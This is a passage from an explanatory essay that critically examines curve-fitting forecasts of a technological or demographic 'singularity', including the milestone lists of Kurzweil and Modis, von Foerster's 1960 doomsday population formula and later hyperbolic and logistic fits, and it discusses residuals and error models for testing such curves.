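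| Renaissance, printing | Industrial Revolution | 539 | 316 | 0.59 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | Internet | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

Without the Big Bang, which Kurzweil also left out, the list has 26 gaps. All are between 38% and 90% of the age, and the median is 52%.

### What random dates would give

It helps to know how straight a line to expect from dates that nobody chose with acceleration in mind. The usual measure of straightness is R-squared, the share of the variation in the plotted values that a fitted line accounts for. It equals 1 when every point lies on the line.

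Suppose a compiler picks 27 dates between 10 billion years ago and 5 years ago, a range of 9.3 powers of ten, and spreads them evenly over the logarithm of age, so that each power of ten gets about the same number of dates. If the spacing is perfectly even, each age is 2.28 times the next one, and the gap between them is 56% of the older age. Plotted against age on logarithmic axes, the gaps form an exact straight line with a slope of 1.

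Now let the dates fall at random along the same logarithmic scale. The average slope is still about 1, because the ratio between neighbouring ages has no tendency to change along the scale. R-squared follows from two variances. Points spread evenly over a length $L$ have a variance of $L^2/12$, which is 7.2 for 9.3 powers of ten. The distance below the diagonal varies much less. For random points at this density, its variance is about 0.20. So

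$$R^2 \approx \frac{7.2}{7.2 + 0.2} \approx 0.97.$$

Most such random lists would also have a slope within 0.07 of 1. We should therefore expect a slope near 1 and an R-squared of 0.97 from a list that merely covers every power of ten equally.

Not every list produces the line. If the 27 dates were evenly spaced in ordinary time, they would be 385 million years apart and the chart would show a horizontal line. The line slopes because the list has far more entries per year in recent times than in the distant past. That could be because more happened or because the compiler recorded more of what happened, and the chart would look the same either way.

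Modis's own list is straighter than the random ones, with a slope of 0.99 and an R-squared of 0.999 on Kurzweil's axes. Much of this regularity can be explained without a law, by the widening time buckets from which Modis drew his milestones. Modis (2025) says in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* that the buckets in the updated version of the list widen by a constant factor, which makes them equally wide on a logarithmic scale. Placing one random date in each of 27 equal buckets on that scale gives an expected R-squared of about 0.995. Averaging the dates in each cluster then tends to remove extreme values and make the spacing more even.

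Panov didn't average clusters this way, and his list also gives a very straight line, so Modis's averaging can't be the whole explanation. But a compiler working by judgement can get a similar result by dropping an entry that follows too soon after another and looking for something to fill a long gap.

### Real acceleration or denser memory

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, a 2006 blog post, offers a reason why compilers might space their entries this way. According to the post, someone who wants to cover a very long period and still include recent events will naturally use a timeline marked in powers of ten. If they space events evenly along it, the gaps between events are proportional to how long ago the events happened. Someone in 1600 might have listed as many world-changing events in the previous century as we would for the twentieth. A modern compiler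 reduces that century to "the Reformation" but lists radio, flight, nuclear weapons and the Internet separately.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised the same suspicion about his own list, which places major events in human history at powers of two lifetimes before a future endpoint. With lifetimes of 80 years, modern humans spread from Africa $2^9$ lifetimes (about 41,000 years) before the endpoint, writing appeared $2^6$ lifetimes (about 5,100 years) before it, and printing $2^4$ lifetimes (about 1,300 years). In such a series, the gap from each event to the next is half the time from that event to the endpoint, which is close to the median fraction in Modis's list.

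In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber then asked whether such lists just reflect how people allocate memory. Perhaps both individuals and history books give equal space to intervals that double in length as they go back, so that the period between two and four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period between four and eight. He repeated the idea in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), adding that it might explain why there have always been plenty of prophets who think the end is near. In the same paper he invited readers to allow each date an error of not much more than 10%, which is about 4,000 years either way for the spread from Africa. That margin makes it fairly easy to find something important near each power of two.

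The memory argument shows that a straight line would appear even if the pace of change had been steady, but it doesn't show that the pace was steady. The 2006 blog post also suggests that some of the acceleration is real, because a growing population should produce more breakthroughs per century. Its author suspected that both effects were at work but could not separate them with such sparse data. In the very early universe, events really are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Physicists place important changes at tiny fractions of a second after the Big Bang, then at minutes, then at hundreds of thousands of years. Korotayev accordingly finds that cosmic development slowed down over the first few billion years. We can trust the pattern there because physics explains how an expanding universe cools, and that explanation doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events.

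Old chronologies could help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the pace of change has followed a hyperbola with a blow-up date of 2029, so that each gap is about half the time remaining. After a milestone in 1700, the next would be due about 165 years later, in 1865, so a strict compiler in 1800 would usually have had little or nothing to list for the previous century. If the line instead appears because people remember recent events better, compilers in 1800 would have filled that century with important events, and the gaps in their lists would shrink toward 1800. Henry Adams, writing in 1909, put the limit of thought in 1921, which fits the memory explanation, though he is only one case.

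### Extending the line to the present

Kurzweil's line of milestones stops about thirty years before his book came out. The journalist Kevin Drum, who otherwise agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, complained in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* that ending the chart there was cheating. He extended the line to the month before he was writing, and it implied that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. They plainly weren't, so he asked what had gone wrong.

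Because of how the axes are defined, a one-month-old milestone can appear on this chart only if another has followed it within a month, and a two-week-old milestone only if another has followed within two weeks. Drum's result shows that the line can't be a forecast. It is poor evidence that progress has fallen behind, because the extended line was never a prediction about particular calendar years.

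The technology writer Kevin Kelly reproduced Drum's version of the chart and drew a more general conclusion. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he argued that any such chart points to a singularity "now", whenever someone draws it. If Benjamin Franklin had made one in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but any other observer would do.)

Kelly is right about the axis. Zero age is the present, and on a line with a slope of 1 the gap shrinks to zero as the age does. His explanation is weaker, because exponential growth makes a straight line only when the time axis is linear, not on a log-log chart as he says. Whether Franklin's chart would have been straight depends on what he would have put on it. On Modis's list, the gap from the Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution is 93% of the Renaissance's age when counted from 1800, compared with 59% when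 counted from 2000, so the line would have started to bend toward the diagonal. It would have stayed straight only if Franklin had added events from his own time, as he would have done if the memory argument is right.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a straight line may be extended only when time is on a linear axis and the other quantity is on a logarithmic one, and only after checking that nothing will stop the growth. A logarithmic axis for age has no room for the future. He said the milestone charts were meant only to show that there had been acceleration in the past. He added that by the singularity he didn't mean a point of infinite growth, and that a better comparison was with the edge of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see.

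This is mathematically correct, but it means that a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity" has no bearing on when the singularity will come. Even the remaining claim, that the chart shows past acceleration, requires the entries to be comparable across billions of years, and the memory argument is a reason to doubt that they are.

Kurzweil based his date of 2045 on other trends, mainly the falling price of computing. He estimated that simulating a human brain would take up to $10^{16}$ calculations a second, and projected machines billions of times more powerful than that by the 2040s. He also expected researchers to work out how the brain operates within about twenty years. Objections to the milestone chart don't address these estimates, which anyone disputing 2045 would have to challenge directly.

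The book's one claim about milestones that can be checked in calendar time is that the rate of "paradigm shifts", Kurzweil's term for fundamental changes of technical approach, doubles every decade. He supported it with a different chart, of how quickly people took up successive communication technologies, such as the telephone, television and the mobile phone. If the rate had doubled every decade in Modis's list, it would have risen 32-fold between 1900 and 1950. The gap after the 1900 milestone is 50 years and the gap after the 1950 milestone is 45, so the rate rose by about 11%.

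### Korotayev's two hyperbolas

Andrey Korotayev avoided Kurzweil's problem with the present by measuring time from a future date that the data could choose. He worked with one divided by the gap and searched for the end date at which a hyperbola fitted best. Korotayev found

$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

for the Modis list that Kurzweil had used, with an R-squared of 0.999. For Panov's list, Bellina and colleagues give the corresponding fit as

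$$y = \frac{1.886}{2027 - t}.$$

Here $y$ is the number of milestones per year and $t$ is the calendar year. The first formula gives roughly one milestone per thousand years around AD 29, 2,000 years before 2029, and one per century around 1829, 200 years before it. Korotayev is right that this isn't the exponential pattern Kurzweil described. He thinks the 2029 date probably marks a turning point after which the pace will slow, not a point at which change becomes infinitely fast.

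The very high R-squared is weak evidence for the curve, because the gaps in Modis's list range from 45 years to six billion, and R-squared compares the curve's errors with that spread. A curve whose predicted gaps were typically wrong by a factor of nearly four would still score about 0.95. The time remaining and the gap also share a quantity, as the two axes of Kurzweil's chart do. For most milestones on the list, the number of years left until 2029 is almost the same as the milestone's age in 2000.

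For the same reason, R-squared hardly distinguishes between end dates. Fitting Modis's 26 gaps with the blow-up date fixed in advance gives these values.

| Blow-up date | R-squared |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9987 |
| 2029 | 0.9990 |
| 2100 | 0.9985 |

The first row is close to Kelly's "now", since Modis counted ages from 2000. An end date that had already arrived when Kurzweil published fits nearly as well as 2029, and so does one 71 years later. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) warned in another context that a high correlation doesn't make a curve a good description, since two straight lines, one almost vertical and one almost horizontal, are perfectly correlated.

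The formula is equivalent to an even spread on a logarithmic scale. If the rate is proportional to one divided by the time left, the number of milestones rises by the same amount each time the time left shrinks to a tenth. Bellina and colleagues show this by plotting the running count of milestones against the logarithm of age. They propose that new things arise by combining existing ones, so each milestone multiplies the number of possible combinations, which in continuous time leads to a hyperbola for the rate. This mechanism is plausible for inventions, but they acknowledge that they know of no specific mechanism behind these milestones and therefore assumed that any combination of existing elements could matter. Their model shows that real acceleration could produce the curve, but a compiler using a logarithmic timeline could also produce it.

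Applied one gap at a time from the Internet in 1995, Korotayev's formula predicts further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the middle of 2026. Whether these predictions hold depends on how strictly the compiler of the list chooses milestones. A generous compiler could fill the first two places, with deep learning and CRISPR gene editing in 2012, and mRNA vaccines and protein structure prediction in 2020. A stricter compiler might say that nothing since 1995 compares with the Internet, or that only AI does.

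### Modis's logistic alternative

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the list that Kurzweil made famous. He assumed that the complexity each milestone adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next one, and plotted these values against the milestone's position in the list instead of its date. He then fitted two curves to them, an exponential and a symmetric curve that rises to a peak and falls, which is the growth rate of a logistic curve.

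The two curves fit nearly all the data equally well. Modis says that the values are purely exponential up to about the fall of Rome and that the curves differ mainly at the last value, the gap between 1950 and 1995. The exponential curve predicted a shorter gap. But the curves' forecasts differ by centuries. His later paper on entropy and complexity gives these dates for the next five milestones.

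| Milestone number | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The "exponential" column is exponential only in the milestone's number. In calendar time, each gap is a little less than half the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total and the dates converge on about 2021. The forecast therefore behaves like a hyperbola with a blow-up date, and its failure doesn't test exponential growth at a constant yearly rate. Modis wrote in 2012 that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, but the pattern in his own table puts infinitely many milestones before 2025.

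In a 2020 update, Modis reported that none of the milestones predicted by the exponential trend for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The logistic trend put the next one around 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He took this as confirmation that a singularity wasn't coming.

In his 2025 paper, he counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable in importance to the Internet. He refits the curve to fourteen milestones of human history and puts the next one in about 2050 to 2052. If we accept his list, the gap after the Internet was 28 years. The logistic curve had predicted 38 years, which was ten too many, and the exponential curve had predicted 14, which was half the gap, so the logistic curve did better. The refit also made the forecast for the milestone after AI earlier, moving it from 2078 to about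 2050, so the forecast still depends heavily on the latest entry.

### Who decides when a milestone has arrived

Whether we should accept the list is a harder question, because Modis both made the forecast and decided what counted as fulfilling it. He took steps to limit his own influence. He emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, and four well-known scientists, two of them laureates, looked at his list and each suggested one or two additions. He also reused Sagan's and Boyer's lists and one he had compiled with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. He added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited.

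None of the three older lists could have included AI in 2023, because all three date from 2002 or earlier. The entry must have come from ChatGPT's list as Modis edited it, from one of the four scientists, or from Modis himself, so it isn't an outside check on the forecast. That doesn't make it a bad choice, and plenty of people would agree with it today.

A milestone's date is as open to choice as its place on the list. Modis says he dates milestones to when society began to feel their impact significantly. His 2026 list puts AI and social media in one cluster dated 2023, although social media had hundreds of millions of users well before then. Dating the cluster to 2012, when deep learning began to outperform older methods of recognizing images, would shorten the last gap from 28 years to 17. The complexity he assigns to the Internet would then rise by about two-thirds, and the complexity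 values would still be climbing steeply, with little sign of the peak that the logistic curve requires.

In a fair test, someone other than Modis would decide before 2050 who will compile the next lists, how many compilers must name an event for it to count, and how to date it. His paper already has part of such a rule, defining a "major" milestone as one that occurs at least twice in the pooled data. Applying the rule to lists by compilers who had never heard of the forecast could show whether a milestone of the predicted size had come on time.

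## Fitting curves to measured quantities: genomes and population

Modis had to decide whether AI counted as a milestone before he could test his forecast of the next one. Forecasts of world population don't have this problem, because each value belongs to a particular year, a second team can repeat the count, and a forecast for 2025 can be checked against that year's count.

These advantages weaken further back in time. Few countries took regular censuses before the nineteenth century, so researchers reconstruct earlier world totals from tax rolls, settlement sizes and similar evidence. Johansen and Sornette remark that the population figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression model. Suppose a demographer has estimates for the years 1000 and 1500 and fills in the centuries between them at a constant growth rate. The filled-in values will lie on an exponential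 curve, whatever happened in those centuries. Anyone who later treats them as data will get a closer fit and be more confident in the resulting date, despite having no more information.

Researchers sometimes estimate one quantity from another. Hanson (2000) describes how the economic historian Brad De Long estimated gross world product for periods without records, using a relation between population growth and output per person. Curves fitted to population and to output will therefore tend to agree for those periods.

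### Genome size and the age of life

*Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) fits an exponential curve to the complexity of living things, measured as the number of base pairs of functional, non-repeated DNA in an organism. Total DNA would not have worked as a measure, because some single-celled organisms have far more of it than humans do.

Sharov and Gordon compared the genome sizes of five groups of organisms: prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria), eukaryotes (cells with one), worms, fish and mammals. The sizes lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against the time each group arose, with genome size doubling about every 376 million years. The line reaches a single base pair 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion, if it is extended back. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so they concluded that life began elsewhere and arrived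 from space.

The series pairs ancient dates with the genomes of living species, which substitute for those of their remote ancestors because nobody has DNA from a bacterium that lived 3.5 billion years ago. Each date also reduces the gradual origin of a whole group to a single point, which is the problem described earlier for milestones.

The result also depends on which lineages go into the series. Each group on the chart is more complex than the one before, but bacteria have also kept evolving. From the largest known genomes, Sharov and Gordon calculate a doubling time of 756 million years for bacteria (13 million base pairs) and 1,080 million years for archaea, the other main group of prokaryotes (5 million base pairs). Extrapolating back to one base pair at those rates puts the origin of life about 18 billion years ago for bacteria and 24 billion for archaea, both earlier than the Big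 Bang, which was about 13.8 billion years ago.

Sharov and Gordon take the slower rates as a sign that growth sped up when eukaryotes appeared, which would make life even older than 9.7 billion years. But the bacterial line can't have started before the universe did, so it must once have grown faster than it does now. Sharov and Gordon could reply that bacteria later ran into limits, and they do mention some, such as poor error correction when copying DNA. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the growth rate isn't constant, and the extrapolation needs a constant rate.

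The main dispute is about the earliest period. Some biologists, including Eugene Koonin and Michael Galperin, have suggested that evolution was much faster at first because the earliest organisms had no competitors. Growing from one base pair to the half million of a simple bacterium within 500 million years would have required 19 doublings of about 26 million years each, which is 14 times the fitted rate. Sharov and Gordon think early evolution was, if anything, slower than their fitted rate, because the first organisms lacked the chemistry to make their own ingredients and the machinery to copy long molecules.

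The chart can't settle this because nearly two-thirds of the line, from 9.7 to about 3.5 billion years ago, has no data points. Sharov and Gordon also accept that rates can change enormously. They say human functional complexity now doubles about every 20 years, thanks to language, books and computers.

The final objection is to treating the origin of life as the point where a line meets an axis. Sharov and Gordon describe the origin as gradual, beginning with simple molecules that functioned as a single DNA unit, so where to start counting is a choice. Counting from the first system with 100 base pairs' worth of information moves the date from 9.7 to 7.2 billion years ago, a change as large as their stated margin of error. Another measure of complexity they cite put the origin at 5 to 6 billion years ago.

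### The 1960 population formula

The best-known fit to a measured quantity is in *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, which leads to a logistic curve. *Doomsday* argued that humans might be different because they can communicate. Animals that can't cooperate compete for food and space, but people can form coalitions and act almost like a single player in a game against nature, so a larger population might grow faster.

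To test the idea, they collected 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They left out any that seemed merely to repeat another estimate, a precaution that would have helped with the pooled lists of milestones. The best fit was

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ the calendar year. The typical deviation from the data was about 7%. The error range was 5.5 years either way for the blow-up date and 0.009 either way for the exponent. With an exponent so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time left until the blow-up date.

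The fitted date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day in the title of von Foerster's paper, Friday 13 November, was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

Von Foerster and colleagues predicted an infinite population only if, as their subtitle says, growth continued as it had for two thousand years. They didn't expect that outcome, and wanted to show that such growth couldn't be allowed to continue. Optimists at the time trusted technology to feed everyone, while pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists about food, and joked that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just over two children.

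Some of the press took the date more literally. Two weeks after the paper came out, Science News ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). In January 2026, Cyprus Mail's *All the usual culprits prophesying disaster with AI putting its oar in* (2026) still listed it among the year's predictions of doom. As of 7 October 2026, the date is about five weeks away and the world has about 8.3 billion people.

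### How the formula performed

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Formula ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.94 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.12 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 1.55 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 11.7 |

For more than thirty years, the formula if anything underestimated population. In an abstract for a talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms notes that actual population was still above the formula's estimate in 1994. After that, the estimates quickly became far too high. Even with the blow-up date moved to 2032, the late end of its error range, the formula would give about 25 billion people for 2025.

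Checking the growth rate would have revealed the problem much sooner. The formula's percentage growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.7% in 1970, 2.7% in 1990 and 53% in 2025. Actual growth peaked at about 2.1% around 1970 and has since fallen below 1%. Because population had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s, it stayed above the formula's total until the mid-1990s. Comparing only the totals in 1990 would therefore have shown a good fit, twenty years after the growth rate had peaked.

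Running the formula backwards gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is at least conceivable, and a population of one about 200 billion years ago. Von Foerster and colleagues included this result for fun, and explained that the formula loses its meaning for creatures that can't communicate. Sharov and Gordon did much the same calculation when they ran their line back to one base pair, but they treated the answer as a discovery about where life began.

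### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper suggested that cooperation speeds up growth but didn't explain how. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism that combines two assumptions. The first is that a larger population produces new technology faster, because it has more potential inventors and everyone can use what any of them invents. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population, so when better methods produce more food, the population grows until people are no better off than before.

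Johansen and Sornette summarize the model in three equations. Write $L$ for population, $A$ for the level of technology, $Y$ for total output and $\bar{y}$ for the output one person needs to survive. Then

$$\frac{Y}{L} = \bar{y}, \qquad Y = Y_0 (AL)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = BLA.$$

The number $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, so doubling the workforce less than doubles output, as happens when the same land has to support more people. $Y_0$ and $B$ are constants. If output per person stays at $\bar{y}$, population has to rise in step with $A^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$. Technology grows at the percentage rate $BL$, so population grows at a fixed multiple of that rate:

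$$\frac{1}{L}\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,BL.$$

Doubling the population therefore doubles the percentage growth rate. This is hyperbolic growth with $\varepsilon = 1$, almost exactly the value von Foerster and colleagues found by fitting.

Kremer compared growth rates with population sizes back to one million BC and found them roughly proportional. The ancient figures are very uncertain, but he also used a test that doesn't rely on them. The end of the last Ice Age, about 12,000 years ago, separated several populations from one another for thousands of years. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have ended up with better technology.

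Passages quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* and Collins's *More people, more ideas* show that the results by 1500 match this prediction. Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most land and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania lacked even mainland Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

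If size had nothing to do with technology, five regions would fall into this order by chance only once in 120 times. But larger landmasses have more species of plants and animals that people might domesticate, which is part of the geographer Jared Diamond's explanation for the same ranking. Kremer's comparison also uses land area in place of population. The comparison is good evidence that size helps, but weaker evidence that the number of inventors is the reason.

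Neither test supports a blow-up date, because the model predicts one only if population keeps rising in step with what technology can support (the Malthusian assumption). Kremer claims only that growth was proportional to population over most of history. In the twentieth century, people became richer and began having fewer children, so population stopped keeping pace with technology. The average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in 1960 to a little over two. This is close to what von Foerster and colleagues recommended, and it happened mostly without the population control mechanism they proposed, which they called a "peoplo-stat".

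### 2052 and a change of regime

Johansen and Sornette fitted similar curves to population figures for the years 0 to 1998. A plain power law, like the 1960 formula, gave a blow-up date of 2078. They then added a wave whose peaks get closer together as the date approaches, to capture the ups and downs around the trend. The best fit with the wave gave 2056, and another solution gave 2079.

To see how stable the result was, they fitted the wavy curve to eight versions of the data, leaving out a few of the earliest or latest points or adding one for 1999. Seven versions gave similar answers. They set aside the eighth, which stopped at 1970, and settled on 2052, give or take 10 years.

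That range shows how much the date varies when the data change slightly, but not how much it varies with the choice of curve. The plain power law gives 2078 and the other wavy solution gives 2079, both outside the range. The wavy curve has about a quarter of the power law's error, but it has seven adjustable numbers and not many data points to fit.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed. They interpreted the blow-up date as a sign of a change of regime, and compared the slowdown to a coin spinning down on a table. The coin's motion would in theory speed up without limit, but friction stops it just before the end. On their view, the peak in growth around 1970 showed that humanity had already entered the transition. The peak came about 80 years before the predicted date, a gap of only 4% of the two thousand years of data.

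This is a sensible way to read a formula that can't hold to its end, but it makes the date hard to test, because faster growth would confirm the approach to a singularity and slower growth would confirm that the transition had begun. They did not predict what would follow, but their scenarios include an ecological crisis, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and a new burst of growth after people settle other planets.

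Johansen and Sornette did make checkable forecasts about the American stock market. They argued that population, technology and capital drive one another, so all three can accelerate together even if none would alone. They fitted a related curve to the Dow Jones index and got a blow-up date of 2053. The curve put the index between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018 to 2020, and at 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024, and it ended 2025 at about half the level forecast for 2026. Johansen and Sornette had warned that the extrapolation would become unreliable closer to the blow-up date. As with the 1960 formula, the forecast was roughly right for two decades and then much too high.

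### The end of hyperbolic growth

Yakovenko's paper has the advantage of data up to 2023. He applies the test described earlier, plotting one divided by population so that hyperbolic growth appears as a falling straight line. He finds that no single hyperbola fits the whole record and divides the record into four periods.

| Period | Pattern of growth | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BC | Exponential, multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years | None |
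| 3000 BC–AD 1700 | Gradually faster than exponential | 3130 |
| 1700–2000 | Close to hyperbolic | 2030 |
| After 2000 | Slower than the hyperbola | None |

Around 1700, the number of people added each year quadrupled relative to the earlier trend, and the blow-up date moved forward by 1,100 years. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and supports this by showing that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. Even a perfect fit to the older data would not have predicted the change.

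After 2000 the points rise above the straight line, so population is no longer heading for infinity. Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with

$$N(t) = \frac{C}{\sqrt{(2030 - t)^2 + \tau^2}}, \qquad C = 2.63 \times 10^{11}, \quad \tau = 32 \text{ years}.$$

Well before 2030, $\tau$ makes little difference and the formula is almost a hyperbola. Near 2030, $\tau$ keeps the denominator from reaching zero, and population peaks at about 8.23 billion. Yakovenko suggests that growth has to slow then because its characteristic time, after shrinking for centuries, has become as short as a human life.

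The slowdown after 2000 is clear in the data, but the peak in 2030 comes mostly from the choice of formula. The curve is symmetrical, so population has to fall as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. The physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed another way of rounding off the same hyperbola, in which population levels off instead of falling. Yakovenko rejects it because it requires the number of people added each year to peak in 2030, and that number peaked decades earlier. This is a good reason to reject Kapitza's curve, but it doesn't show that Yakovenko's is right.

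Recent figures already count against the 2030 peak. The United Nations estimates that population reached 8.23 billion in 2025 and that births still exceed deaths by about 70 million a year. Yakovenko fitted the World Bank's slightly lower figures, but the difference is only a year or two of growth. For population to fall from a 2030 peak to 5.8 billion by 2062, deaths would have to exceed births by an average of about 75 million a year.

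The United Nations expects population to peak in the mid-2080s. Its forecast has an important advantage over any curve fitted to total population because it uses people's ages. Most of the women who will have children in the next twenty years have already been born, and demographers know roughly how many there are. The forecast could still be wrong about how many children they will have, and Yakovenko points out that the UN has recently been moving its predicted peak earlier. He acknowledges that the decline might come a decade or two after 2030.

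### Continuous time and discrete steps

All these blow-up dates depend on treating time as continuous. As mentioned earlier, the date disappears if the same rule works in fixed steps, and Bellina and colleagues apply this to population. Their own continuous fit, to figures from 1000 to 2020, gives a blow-up date of 2084. The version in yearly steps is

$$N_{t+1} = N_t + \gamma N_t^2, \qquad \gamma = 2.01 \times 10^{-12}.$$

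The continuous formula has no value after 2084, but the stepwise one can go on for as long as anyone cares to calculate it. Their stepwise model of milestones likewise puts one in 2065, after the continuous version's blow-up date of 2058. (Both dates include the 20-year slip described earlier.)

They are right about the mathematics, but removing the blow-up date doesn't improve the forecast. The table starts from 7.79 billion people in 2020 and applies their rule continuously, in yearly steps, and in 25-year steps (about one human generation).

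| Year | Continuous | Yearly steps | 25-year steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 12.8 billion | 12.6 billion | 10.8 billion |
| 2070 | 35.9 billion | 32.6 billion | 16.7 billion |
| 2095 | no value | a number with more than 70 digits | 30.8 billion |

In 2084, when the continuous formula reaches infinity, the yearly version gives about 175 billion people. Eleven years later, its result is still finite but too large to be meaningful. The 25-year version uses the same growth rule but stays within imaginable limits for much longer. Anyone using a stepwise model therefore has to justify the length of the step, which can affect the result more than the fitted constant does.

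The yearly rule also overestimates growth from the start. It predicts that population will rise by about 120 million in the first year, which is 60% more than the average yearly rise of about 75 million between 2020 and 2023. Bellina and colleagues nevertheless describe these figures as in line with each other. They force their curve to pass through the 2020 population, which already reflects fifty years of slowing growth, and then assume that growth will speed up again.

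Steps that keep shrinking can still produce a blow-up, as in Solomonoff's model. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that a blow-up is still possible when the steps come at random times. In their models, a fixed delay before each improvement takes effect prevents a blow-up, much as a minimum step length does in Ord's analysis.

Human reproduction has delays of this kind. A pregnancy takes nine months, and a child needs well over a decade to grow up and have children. The growth predicted by the 1960 formula therefore became biologically impossible before the formula's blow-up date. At the start of 2024, it required the population to grow by 34% a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so even if every one of them had a baby that year and nobody died, growth would have fallen well short.

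## Testing a fitted curve

Von Foerster's population formula still gave good totals in 1990, twenty years after the real growth rate had begun to fall below the rate it implied. Simple checks can catch this kind of failure early. The easiest use only the data used to fit the curve, while the more demanding ones withhold or alter some of that data to see how much the forecast changes. It makes sense to do the easy checks first, because a curve of the wrong shape gives a misleading error range however carefully it is calculated.

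### Plotting the residuals

A residual is the difference between a measured value and the fitted curve. If the curve suits the data, the residuals scatter above and below zero in no particular order. If they stay on one side of zero for a long stretch, or trace a bend, the curve probably has the wrong shape.

R-squared can miss this completely. The table shows an exponential fitted by least squares to the logarithms of five estimates of world population.

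| Year | Population (billions) | Exponential fit | Population relative to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.99 | 0.84 | +18% |
| 1850 | 1.26 | 1.29 | −3% |
| 1900 | 1.65 | 2.00 | −17% |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 3.09 | −19% |
| 2000 | 6.2 | 4.78 | +30% |

The curve has a respectable R-squared of 0.91, but population is above it at both ends and below it in the middle, so the growth rate must have risen over the period. Halley (2026), in *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model*, uses world population as his example of this upward bend on a logarithmic axis. A forecast from the fitted exponential starting in 2000 would have begun about 23% too low and then grown too slowly.

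Analysts can also read too much into residuals. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* links a small disturbance in population growth around 1973 to young people's rejection of the existing social order and to the first energy crisis. Either explanation could be right, but almost any bump in a long series will coincide with some notable event.

### Choosing a model of the errors

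Every least-squares fit implicitly assumes something about the errors. Fitting the raw figures is reasonable if every population estimate is off by a similar number of people, but fitting the logarithms is better if the estimates are off by a similar percentage.

Fitting a line to $1/N$ is riskier. A 5% error in the population of 1800 changes $1/N$ by about 0.05, with $N$ in billions. An ordinary straight-line fit gives an error of 0.05 the same weight in every year, but in 2020 an error that size would mean miscounting the population by more than two billion. The fit therefore needs weights to keep the old figures from having far too much influence.

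Errors can also accumulate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare two models of a technology's cost. Write $y_t$ for the logarithm of the cost in year $t$ and $\mu$ for its average yearly change. The usual model is

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is that year's error. A bad year has no effect on the next one, and the cost returns to the trend line. Their alternative is a random walk with a trend,

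$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

in which each shock $n_t$ stays in the cost permanently. If a shortage raises the price by 10%, the forecast for every later year rises by 10% too.

With 21 yearly observations and yearly errors of the same typical size, the slope of the trend is about six times as uncertain if the errors accumulate as it is if they are independent. When errors accumulate, the best estimate of the slope is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them. The other values help measure how noisy the series is, but they don't affect the estimate of the slope.

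Accumulating errors can also produce long runs of residuals on one side of the curve, as a wrongly shaped curve does. Farmer and Lafond found most of their series far too short for formal tests to distinguish the two models, so they judged the models partly by their forecasts. The random walk did better on average, especially over short periods.

### Fitting rival curves

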